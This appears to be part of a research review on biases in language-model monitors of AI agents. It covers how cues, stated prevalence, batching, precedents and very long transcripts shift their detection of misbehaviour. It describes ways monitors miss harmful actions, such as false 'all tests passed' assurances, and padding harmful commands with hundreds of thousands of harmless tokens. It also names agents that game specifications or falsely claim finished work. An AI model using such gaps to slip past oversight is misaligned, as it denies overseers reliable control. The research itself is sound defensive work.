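Besides its instructions, a model that reviews code may learn who wrote the code and whether it passed an earlier check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 C or C++ functions with known security flaws, along with the repaired version of each. They changed only a sentence or two around the code. One of these sentences gave the supposed verdict of an automated security analysis. The table shows the published rates for three of the models and the d′ and c calculated from those rates.

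| Model | Earlier verdict | Flawed code flagged | Repaired code flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28% | 23% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| | None given | 52% | 49% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| | Vulnerable | 69% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| | None given | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| | Vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Safe | 90% | 89% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
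| | None given | 90% | 86% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| | Vulnerable | 81% | 78% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

The verdict clearly changed how readily the models flagged code. Llama and Claude flagged much more code after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, while GPT-5.2 flagged less. Across all the models and cues, each extra percentage point of hits came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob that changes how willing a model is to flag code without improving its judgement.

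But these results provide little evidence about whether cues can make a good detector worse, because the models could barely tell flawed functions from repaired ones even without a cue.

Low sensitivity also makes the shifts look less irrational, because an observer who can't tell from the code should rely on outside information. Under the signal detection model, multiplying a shift in c by d′ gives the change in log-odds that would justify it. Claude's criterion moved by 0.95 at a d′ of about 0.25, which corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 1.3. A security tool that was even slightly reliable would justify a change at least that large.

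Shahriar's team argue that the models used the hints as a shortcut. When given a worrying hint, the models flagged more of the repaired code and often described flaws that didn't exist, whereas a closer reading would have found nothing wrong. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 newly flagged nine flawed functions when a sentence attributed the code to a senior security engineer, but it named the real flaw in only two. A hint may justify suspicion, but a monitor that invents a reason to match it will mislead whoever reviews the alert.

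The strongest effect came from a sentence in the prompt saying that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms. This sentence lowered the share of flawed functions flagged by an average of 25 percentage points. A sentence about the damage from missed flaws hardly changed that share. A developer could easily add the first kind of sentence to a monitor's prompt to spare reviewers false alarms, which would make the criterion for flagging stricter by an unknown amount.

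Hints about who wrote the code affected models very differently. Llama 3.3 caught 85% of flawed functions when they were attributed to a first-time contributor with a poor record, and 39% of the same functions when they were attributed to a productive veteran. Claude's average barely changed whether the named author was a junior developer or a senior security engineer, although it caught 12 flaws only under the junior's name and 15 only under the senior's.

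Borderline cases seem most vulnerable to such hints. Author hints changed detection by 17 points for flaws a reviewer can find only by following the program's logic, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found a similar pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Most of the irrelevant cues they tested mainly flipped verdicts the models had been unsure of. These models were more biased than language model judges from 2026 but 37 times cheaper, so they would be tempting for monitoring at scale.

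### Accounts of careful work

An agent's transcript usually includes its own description of what it checked. In the study of AI overseers mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues varied this description and kept everything else the same. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or failed one. The overseer saw customer reviews, including the one that exposed the error, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The table pools results from five overseers in the version where the reviews didn't name the restaurants.

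| Account shown to the overseer | Errors caught | Sound work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary of four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim to have rechecked the key requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Even a false claim that someone had rechecked the very requirement in question didn't lead the overseers to miss more errors.

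The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. The rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3. For two Claude Opus models it changed by about 10 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-Next was about as confident when it rejected sound work as when it accepted it, so a developer couldn't have used its confidence to filter out the mistakes.

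Much of the suspicion came from how the researchers displayed the evidence. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant names removed that complaint and lowered Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate under the longest account from 96% to 65%. Labelling log excerpts with the command or file they belong to should similarly help a monitor that reads them. Even with the names, false alarms in the three susceptible models rose as the accounts grew longer.

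Chen and colleagues found a clear criterion shift, but their finding that d′ stayed stable is less certain. Nearly every error was caught, so the d′ estimates depend heavily on the correction for perfect scores. The errors were easy to catch because each broke a single requirement and the contrary evidence was always on the page. Anthropic's monitors had a harder task when they accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were a simulation.

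Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models do become less sensitive when they rate an action, such as a code patch, in the same conversation in which they produced it. In a fresh conversation, ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. If ratings of working and broken patches are normally distributed with equal spread, these AUROCs correspond to d′ values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

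Sensitivity fell because the models raised their ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model rated work it had just done, so a test on stored examples could miss it. A monitor that reads transcripts in a fresh call should mostly avoid this bias, even if it is the same model as the agent.

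### Assurances and alarms from other tools

Monitors may also receive output from conventional software, which can miss real problems or report ones that don't exist. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models that audit code treat notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes made specific claims that the model could verify by reading the function. Some falsely assured the model that a flawed function had a safety check, and others falsely warned that a repaired function lacked one. Liu and Gao compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations.

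False assurances led some models to miss more flaws. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they sometimes raised it. DeepSeek's chat model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it.

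To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measured how far each false claim moved verdicts in its own direction:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

If the models followed both kinds of claim equally, the asymmetry would be zero. It averaged 0.16 across the seven later models (interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged almost everything regardless of the notes.

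This result is hard to explain as a simple change in readiness to flag, because false-alarm notes should then have led to more flags on repaired code. But it doesn't give a d′ for either kind of note, because false assurances appeared only on flawed functions and false-alarm notes only on repaired ones. Neither condition therefore has both a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

The models' answers suggest that they checked alarms but accepted assurances without checking them. DeepSeek's chat model disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it, but it often didn't check during the audit. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, however, disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms, and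 false assurances didn't lower its accuracy in the main test.

A false assurance to a monitor might be a log line that wrongly says all tests passed or a person approved an action. A monitor that accepts such a line without checking it would stop searching where a wrong line does the most damage. The same could happen in a chain of monitors if a later stage reads an earlier stage's reassuring summary without the evidence behind it.

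Warnings in the prompt did not reliably improve detection. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek's detection by 18 points on the functions Liu and Gao had used to choose among several prompts. On new functions, the gain was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either.

A separate verification step worked better, though it doubled the number of calls. One call checked each claim against the code, and the audit then received a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On functions from 300 unseen pairs, this raised DeepSeek's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not worsen results when the notes were true. Removing the refuted claims without comment had helped less in an earlier trial. Qwen-Plus's detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

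## Tests that vary how common the problem is

A baggage screener learns over hundreds of bags how rarely weapons turn up, but a monitor that reads each transcript in a fresh call can't learn this from earlier transcripts. If the prompt stays the same, the monitor will treat a given transcript the same way, apart from random variation, whether half of the other transcripts are bad or only one in 10,000 is.

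Prevalence can still influence the model through its prompt, which may state a base rate or include past cases with the decisions reviewers recorded for them. If a developer puts many cases into one prompt or conversation to save money, the other cases and the model's own earlier verdicts can also influence it. Prevalence can also influence the model through its training data, whose labels may come from people who rarely saw the thing they were labelling.

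### Telling the model the rate

In the German-text study mentioned earlier, Laubrock told six small open models, each tested before and after assistant training, that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion had no room to move. Across all 72, the criterion shifted by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Signal detection theory predicts roughly this pattern.

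The size of the shift was wrong, though. Bayes' rule calls for a change of ln 16, or 2.77, in the log-odds, but the models with only pretraining shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six assistant versions by 3.67 to 10.93. If a monitor gave a stated rate just twice its proper weight, it would treat a stated 1% as about 0.01%. These figures are fragile, however, since naming the human share first cut one model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61. The assistant versions also gave more extreme log-odds in general, which explains part of their larger shifts.

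Stating the rate had much less effect in a more practical task. Researchers writing a literature review have to screen hundreds of titles and abstracts for relevant papers. This resembles monitoring because relevant papers are usually rare, and missing one is worse than reading a few extra. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini 6,642 papers from five software engineering reviews, in which between 2.9% and 53% of papers were relevant. The models judged the papers singly and in batches of 20, with and without a sentence stating the true share of relevant papers in the review.

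When the models judged papers one at a time, the sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. When they judged papers in batches, it changed none of Llama's decisions and 0.9% to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The changes had no consistent direction and did not clearly improve either model's results.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Laubrock measured how far the log-odds moved for every text, while Hida and colleagues counted changed decisions, which occur only when a case is close enough to the threshold. Laubrock also compared two very different stated rates, while Hida's team compared giving the true rate with giving none, so a model that already assumed relevant papers were rare had little to correct. But Llama did have something to correct, because its published scores imply that it included about 27% of papers when judging them one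 at a time in the review where 10.5% were relevant. A cautious screener might include too many on purpose, but it should still become more selective when told the true rate, and Llama became only slightly more selective.

### Other cases in the same prompt

Batching had a much larger effect than stating the rate. It changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. The table shows the net change in the share of papers each model included when it judged them in batches instead of one at a time, with no rate stated.

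| Relevant papers in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

In the four reviews where relevant papers were rare, batching made Llama include more of them, the reverse of the human prevalence effect. GPT-5-mini did not shift consistently in either direction in these reviews. Both models became stricter in the balanced review, but one review is too few to establish a pattern, and the five reviews also differ in subject and difficulty.

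Hida and colleagues suggest that a model judging 20 papers together may drift towards including a moderate share of them. The arithmetic makes this plausible. At a prevalence of 2.9%, about 55% of random batches of 20 contain no relevant papers, so a model that tends to pick a few from every batch will include many irrelevant ones. The result would look like the prevalence-induced concept change seen in people.

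In the review with 3.5% relevant papers, batching led Llama to include 29 relevant papers that it had excluded, exclude 13 that it had included, and include 72 more irrelevant ones. Its hit rate rose by about 23 percentage points and its false alarm rate by about 4. Both increases would be expected if Llama's criterion for including papers had become laxer.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a pattern closer to the human one. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media into numbered lists and asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which sentences were harmful. As the harmful share fell from 50% to 5%, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. The share of each list they flagged was close to the true share, though they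 often picked the wrong sentences. When the models judged the same sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many.

So the models seemed to roughly estimate how much harm a list contained. But misses also rose when the team kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and in that test precision also fell. Adding harmless sentences makes the list longer and lowers the prevalence of harmful ones, so the test can't separate the effects of length and prevalence.

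The answer format may explain why the two studies' results differ. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked only for the numbers of the harmful sentences and told the models to output nothing if unsure, so any sentence a model didn't list counted as harmless. Hida's team required a decision on every paper. A developer who batches transcripts would probably be safer asking for a verdict on each one, though nobody has compared the two formats directly.

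### The same case in different company

A model's verdict on a case can depend on which other cases share the prompt, even when the overall prevalence stays the same. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items in each of three tasks, in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in new batches. The five smaller models changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of their star ratings for reviews, which was an easy task.

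Accuracy checks would hardly have revealed this, because AUROC in batches differed from AUROC for single items by between −0.033 and +0.010. The criterion moved more than that in some models. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments when it read them one at a time and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. A developer who measured a monitor's hit rate on single transcripts and then switched to batches could therefore lose many true alerts without any drop in AUROC.

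Xie and Alanwar explain with a simple model why small disturbances change so many verdicts. Suppose each score has a normal distribution across items and batches, and a share D of its variance comes from the batch. If the threshold lies h standard deviations from the mean, then for small D

share of decisions that change ≈ (√(2D) / π) × e^(−h²/2)

With the threshold at the median (h = 0), a D of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions and a D of 10% changes about 14%. The share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of D, so even a minor influence is visible.

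When flags are rare, a low overall rate of changed decisions is weak evidence that a monitor's flags are stable. If a monitor flags 1% of cases, h is 2.33, and a D of 10% changes only about 0.9% of all decisions. But half of those changes are flags that disappear, so a new batch would remove more than 40% of the original flags. This calculation relies on the tail of the normal distribution, which real scores may not follow.

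A majority vote over nine different orders of each batch still left 52% to 60% of the changes between batches. A vote over 15 separate random batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions to save money.

They also found that neighbouring items affect a model's decisions in two ways, through their texts and through the verdicts the model has already given on them. Replacing the earlier verdicts in an unfinished answer changed between 7% and 23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed between 9% and 26%. So a long run of "harmless" verdicts could influence a monitor's next decision, apart from any effect of the harmless transcripts themselves.

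### Earlier verdicts

Experiments on the order of verdicts have produced conflicting results on the direction of that effect. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked three models to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance.

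Some of this gap would arise even if the earlier verdict had no influence. Each proposal appears once per prompt, so after a rejection the remaining proposals are slightly better on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for each proposal's quality, and still found that an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely, for Gemini as well as for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude, the effect extended back three verdicts.

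If monitors behaved the same way, a run of harmless verdicts would make the next flag more likely. But about two-thirds of Gemini's verdicts were acceptances, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs of hundreds of identical verdicts. Strictness also varied from prompt to prompt. When GPT-5.4-mini was one standard deviation more lenient than average on a prompt, the odds of acceptance roughly tripled for every proposal in it.

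Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found the opposite tendency in conversations with an artificial history. Twelve models judged items, including code review and content moderation tasks, either in a new conversation or after a series of turns whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Verdicts shifted toward the history's majority answer by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was about 1.5 times as large after a mostly negative history as after a mostly positive one. Larger models were only slightly less affected.

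Temkit imposed a lopsided history, while the histories in Li and Ding's study came from the models' own mixed verdicts. A monitor that reads rare events in one long conversation would build up a lopsided history by itself, so Temkit's result, which points towards more misses, is probably the better guide. The five-point shift is small compared with the prevalence effect in people, but it could matter more than the average suggests for a threshold that flags very few cases.

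Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, tested much lower rates but did not measure whether the models noticed the failures. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters repeatedly called a tool that failed at rates from 20% to 0.01%. Mao recorded the length of the models' explanations of a failure and how confident they said they were. Explanations grew longer in only one set-up, where they peaked at 28 words at a 5% failure rate and settled at 17 to 19 words at the rarest rates, but the curve was not statistically significant in a regression over 210 failures.

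The study is more useful as a warning about method. A run of 50 calls at a failure rate of 0.0001 has a 99.5% chance of containing no failures, and the random runs at the three lowest rates contained none. Mao therefore had to insert failures after a largely artificial record of successes. Anyone testing a monitor at realistic rates would also have to insert cases of misbehaviour.

### Recorded precedents

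A monitor's prompt may include similar past transcripts and reviewers' decisions about them. If misbehaviour is rare, reviewers will have marked nearly all of those transcripts "harmless". In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such records affect LLM decisions on refunds, warranties and claims. They wrote 65 requests that were borderline under the published policies of nine companies and agencies, and presented each with three nearly identical past cases.

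In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts when shown no past cases. It approved none of six when shown three weaker requests labelled "deny", and all six when the same three were labelled "approve".

Across all 65 requests, changing only the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The table shows the same effect in the six other models, along with the effect of changing the facts of the past cases when they had no labels.

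| Model | Effect of "approve" labels | Effect of facts that favour approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 points | −22 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 points | −20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 points | −27 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | not detected | −13 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not detected | −27 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not detected | −19 points |

The labels made the smaller models' decisions more likely to match them, but the facts had the opposite effect in all six models. For example, ten minutes of hot water seemed like a minor inconvenience when compared with another guest having no water at all. Yao and colleagues can't tell whether the models were reasonably noting what the new request lacked or had become stricter about approving requests.

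When the labels were correct, the two effects largely cancelled out. DeepSeek approved 40% of requests shown with rightly approved cases, 32% of those shown with rightly denied cases, and 52% of those shown with no past cases. This suggests that showing a monitor clearly harmless precedents might not make it more lenient. Showing it bad transcripts that reviewers had wrongly cleared would be more dangerous, because both the labels and the facts would push a susceptible model towards clearing the next transcript.

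Telling DeepSeek that recorded decisions might be wrong reduced the effect of the labels from 39 points to 22. The effect also depended on the past cases closely resembling the request. When they were written for a different request under the same policy, it was about 6 points and could have been chance. All the requests were chosen because DeepSeek wavered on them, so the effects on typical cases are probably smaller. The experiment varied the recorded decisions rather than how common each outcome was, so it shows one way prevalence could affect decisions but doesn't measure that effect.

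### Labels from people who rarely see the target

People's prevalence effect can enter a model through its training labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) traced this from human labellers to neural networks in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In the paper's first study, students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They knew what share of each block was cancerous and got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

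Companies often collect several labels for each item and take the majority, which helps only if most people are right. If each of three people is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each student catches 70% of cancerous cells, a majority vote of three cuts misses from 30% to about 22%. If each catches 48.9%, the average when 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the vote raises misses from 51.1% to 51.6%. This calculation treats all images as equally hard, but the students' real labels showed the same pattern. Larger groups made fewer errors in most conditions, but missed more cancerous cells at 10% prevalence.

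The second study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. The team mixed in images with known answers and gave users feedback on those. For some users, 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50% did. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

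When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false alarm rate, much as short bursts of frequent targets did for airport screeners. The unlabelled images were the same for everyone, so a company can change its labellers' threshold for flagging an item without changing the material they label.

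The team also corrected the probabilities afterwards. Using the images with known answers, they fitted two numbers, α and β, in

corrected log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%. When only a fifth of cells are cancerous, a person who is unsure should give a probability below 50%, and a 50% cut-off then counts the cell as harmless. But if nine people independently lean towards "cancerous", averaging their probabilities understates their combined evidence. When the team also corrected the average of nine people's answers, misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for simple yes-or-no votes from nine people. The corrected average gave about 3% false alarms.

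Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on the different sets of labels and tested them against the true answers. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' errors. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly less than the share that were wrongly labelled. In the group with 20% cancerous feedback images, the networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest cancerous cells.

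A monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts could learn their misses in the same way. Some Anthropic staff dismissed correct flags, and a monitor trained on verdicts like theirs may learn to clear similar cases. Adding more reviewers will help only if most of them would have judged the case correctly. Including transcripts with known answers among those the reviewers judge would let the developer measure and correct the bias before training.

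### The missing experiment

None of these studies used agent transcripts, and only Laubrock's estimated both d′ and c as prevalence changed. A direct test would have a monitor judge the same bad and harmless transcripts at several prevalences, such as 50%, 10% and 1%. Using the same transcripts would remove the main weakness of the comparison between literature reviews, which is that the rarer targets may also have been harder or easier to recognise.

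The experimenter would need to vary the stated rate of misbehaviour separately from the actual rate, for example by saying "1%" in prompts where half the transcripts are bad. A model that judges one transcript per call can't notice the mismatch, as people soon would, so of the two rates only the stated one should affect its judgements. The experiment would show whether current monitors adjust to the stated rate more or less than Bayes' rule requires.

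Testing the actual mix of cases is harder. One bad transcript in a batch of 20 is 5% of the cases, so showing the model a bad transcript at a prevalence of 1% requires a prompt with at least 100 cases. Full transcripts are too long for that, though short excerpts or single actions might fit. The prompts would also have to be the same length at every prevalence, to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of length. Each case would have to appear in several random batches, because the other cases in a batch affect the verdict.

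If the monitor gave suspicion scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the experimenter could estimate d′ (how well it separates bad transcripts from good ones) and c (how reluctant it is to flag a transcript) at several cut-offs. A human-like prevalence effect would raise c when bad cases are rare and leave d′ unchanged. The drift Hida's team saw in Llama would appear as a lower c. With 250 bad transcripts, the experiment could measure a hit rate of 80% to within about five percentage points.

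## Tests of monitors on agent transcripts

Tests of monitors on agent transcripts have mostly varied the kind of misbehaviour and the amount of harmless activity around it, rather than the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour. However, adding harmless activity also makes the misbehaviour a smaller part of each transcript.

### Which misbehaviour monitors recognise

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half showed misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart from the same task. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint in the task steers a model to a wrong answer; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged. Most samples are a few dozen to a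 few thousand tokens long, so they test a monitor's ability to recognise misbehaviour more than its ability to find it in a long record.

Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54), as one would expect if some models flagged transcripts more readily than others. But this correlation accounts for only 29% of the variation, so the models must also have differed in how well they could tell misbehaviour from harmless work. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, for instance, had comparatively low rates of both misses and false alarms.

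Monitors caught safety violations most easily. They missed many cases of sycophancy and bias but raised few false alarms for either, and specification gaming fell in between. Monitors may have missed some of the sycophancy because the questions were hard, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The team counted a response as misbehaviour if it followed the hint to a wrong answer, and a monitor that can't work out the right answer will struggle to tell that the response is wrong.

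In a second version of the test, monitors had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. They missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms, as they would if they had a lower threshold for reporting. The team suspects that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote. The requirement did little to improve detection of sycophancy, which often can't be shown by a single passage. Quotations help reviewers check alerts but don't make the alerts more likely to be right.

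Training a monitor on known misbehaviour mainly helped it catch the same kind. After training on insecure code, a small Qwen model's miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. After training on all 153,581 of the team's samples, it still missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. People have similar trouble with uncommon kinds of target.

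Language models can also be poor at catching failures that aren't rare. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language model judge, for the same amount of human review. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same environments, though not the same tasks.

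### Harmful actions in very long transcripts

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any longer than 100,000. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), built longer ones in two ways. They took a harmless transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and edited one of the agent's actions to include a plainly harmful command, such as one that sent the user's data to an outside address. They also took transcripts from the MonitorBench benchmark, in which an agent does something more subtly dangerous, and joined harmless transcripts to them.

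The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each read a whole transcript, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring, and answered "true" or "false". They missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in the original transcripts. They also missed the obvious commands more often in long transcripts.

The ratio does not reliably show which monitor got worse the most, because it depends heavily on the starting miss rate. A monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% has a ratio of 30, and one whose miss rate rises from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2, but the second ends up missing twice as many harmful actions as the first.

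Detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity added before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor answering without reasoning caught 5% of the harmful actions. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on fell much less. More reasoning usually helped in other tests, but it did not help GPT-5.4 on MonitorBench transcripts that had harmless activity added before them.

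### Was it sensitivity or the criterion?

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false alarm rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths more than comparisons between models. Even for one model, though, the criterion could shift considerably while the false alarm rate stayed below 2%. The table illustrates this with invented rates and the standard signal detection formulas.

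| Invented case | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Long, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Long, with lower sensitivity and the same false alarm rate | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Long, with lower sensitivity and the same hit rate | 90% | 15% | 2.3 | −0.1 |

If the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as transcripts grew longer, misses could quadruple without any loss of sensitivity. Testing about 300 clean transcripts at each length would usually reveal this change, since a 2% rate would produce about six false alarms and a 0.1% rate would usually produce none.

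The effect of position is harder to attribute to the criterion. Suppose a monitor reads a long transcript with a harmful command either in the middle or near the end. Both cases have the same clean version, so the false alarm rate is the same. If the monitor catches fewer commands in the middle, it must be less sensitive to them there. Martin and Roger's results therefore show a loss of sensitivity, though they don't show how much of the effect of length that loss explains.

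Better sets of harmless transcripts are becoming available. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, from September 2026, adds 550 harmless transcripts to a collection of 2,644 attack transcripts. Each harmless transcript is paired with an attack and matched for task, format and model. A monitor that raised no false alarms on all 550 could still raise them on about 0.5% of harmless transcripts in general, so the set is better for testing careful review of selected cases than bulk screening, as its makers intend.

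### Repeated checks, reminders and training

The monitors could recognise the obvious commands when the transcript ended right after them, so Martin and Roger tried checking at many points during a session, each time reading the whole transcript so far. More frequent checks improved detection because one of them was likely to come soon after the harmful action.

A monitor that rereads the transcript after each of 100 equally long actions reads about 50 times as much text as one that checks only at the end, although storing earlier computation can reduce the extra work. False alarms also accumulate, but more slowly than the earlier formula for independent checks implies, because these checks overlap almost completely.

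After every tool call, Martin and Roger inserted a reminder telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped the monitor catch the obvious commands, but not the subtler MonitorBench actions when these had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side.

They also trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on inserted commands greatly improved detection of very similar commands but did not significantly improve results on MonitorBench, in the statistical sense. Training on artificial business logs, where the model had to find spending that broke an approval policy, slightly improved detection of inserted commands and worsened results on MonitorBench. GPT-4.1 mostly got better at finding what it was trained to find, as did the Qwen model trained on insecure code.

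### Harmless transcripts that look suspicious

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, report what looks like the opposite problem. They took transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them, and lengthened them with extra email and file searches, to more than 50,000 tokens in the longest group. They then inserted one of four kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong person or spending from the wrong budget, and made a matching harmless version of each transcript. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored each transcript for suspicion from 1 to 5.

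The team's main measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of harmful transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

They report that when transcripts were longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless ones higher than harmful ones. They call this paranoia. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between harmful and harmless scores fell to about zero above 50,000 tokens.

A gap of zero means that the monitor gives both groups the same average score, which can happen whether it has come to rate everything as suspicious or nothing. Adding a point to every score doesn't change the gap. The gap also ignores how much scores vary within each group. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to a d′ of 3 if the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, but to a d′ of only 1 if it is 1.5.

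The proposed remedy is a ledger, a list of the facts in a transcript that bear on a possible violation. One model reads the whole transcript and compiles the ledger without judging anything. A second model sees only the ledger and scores it against specific rules. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation even in the longest transcripts. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder kinds of violation.

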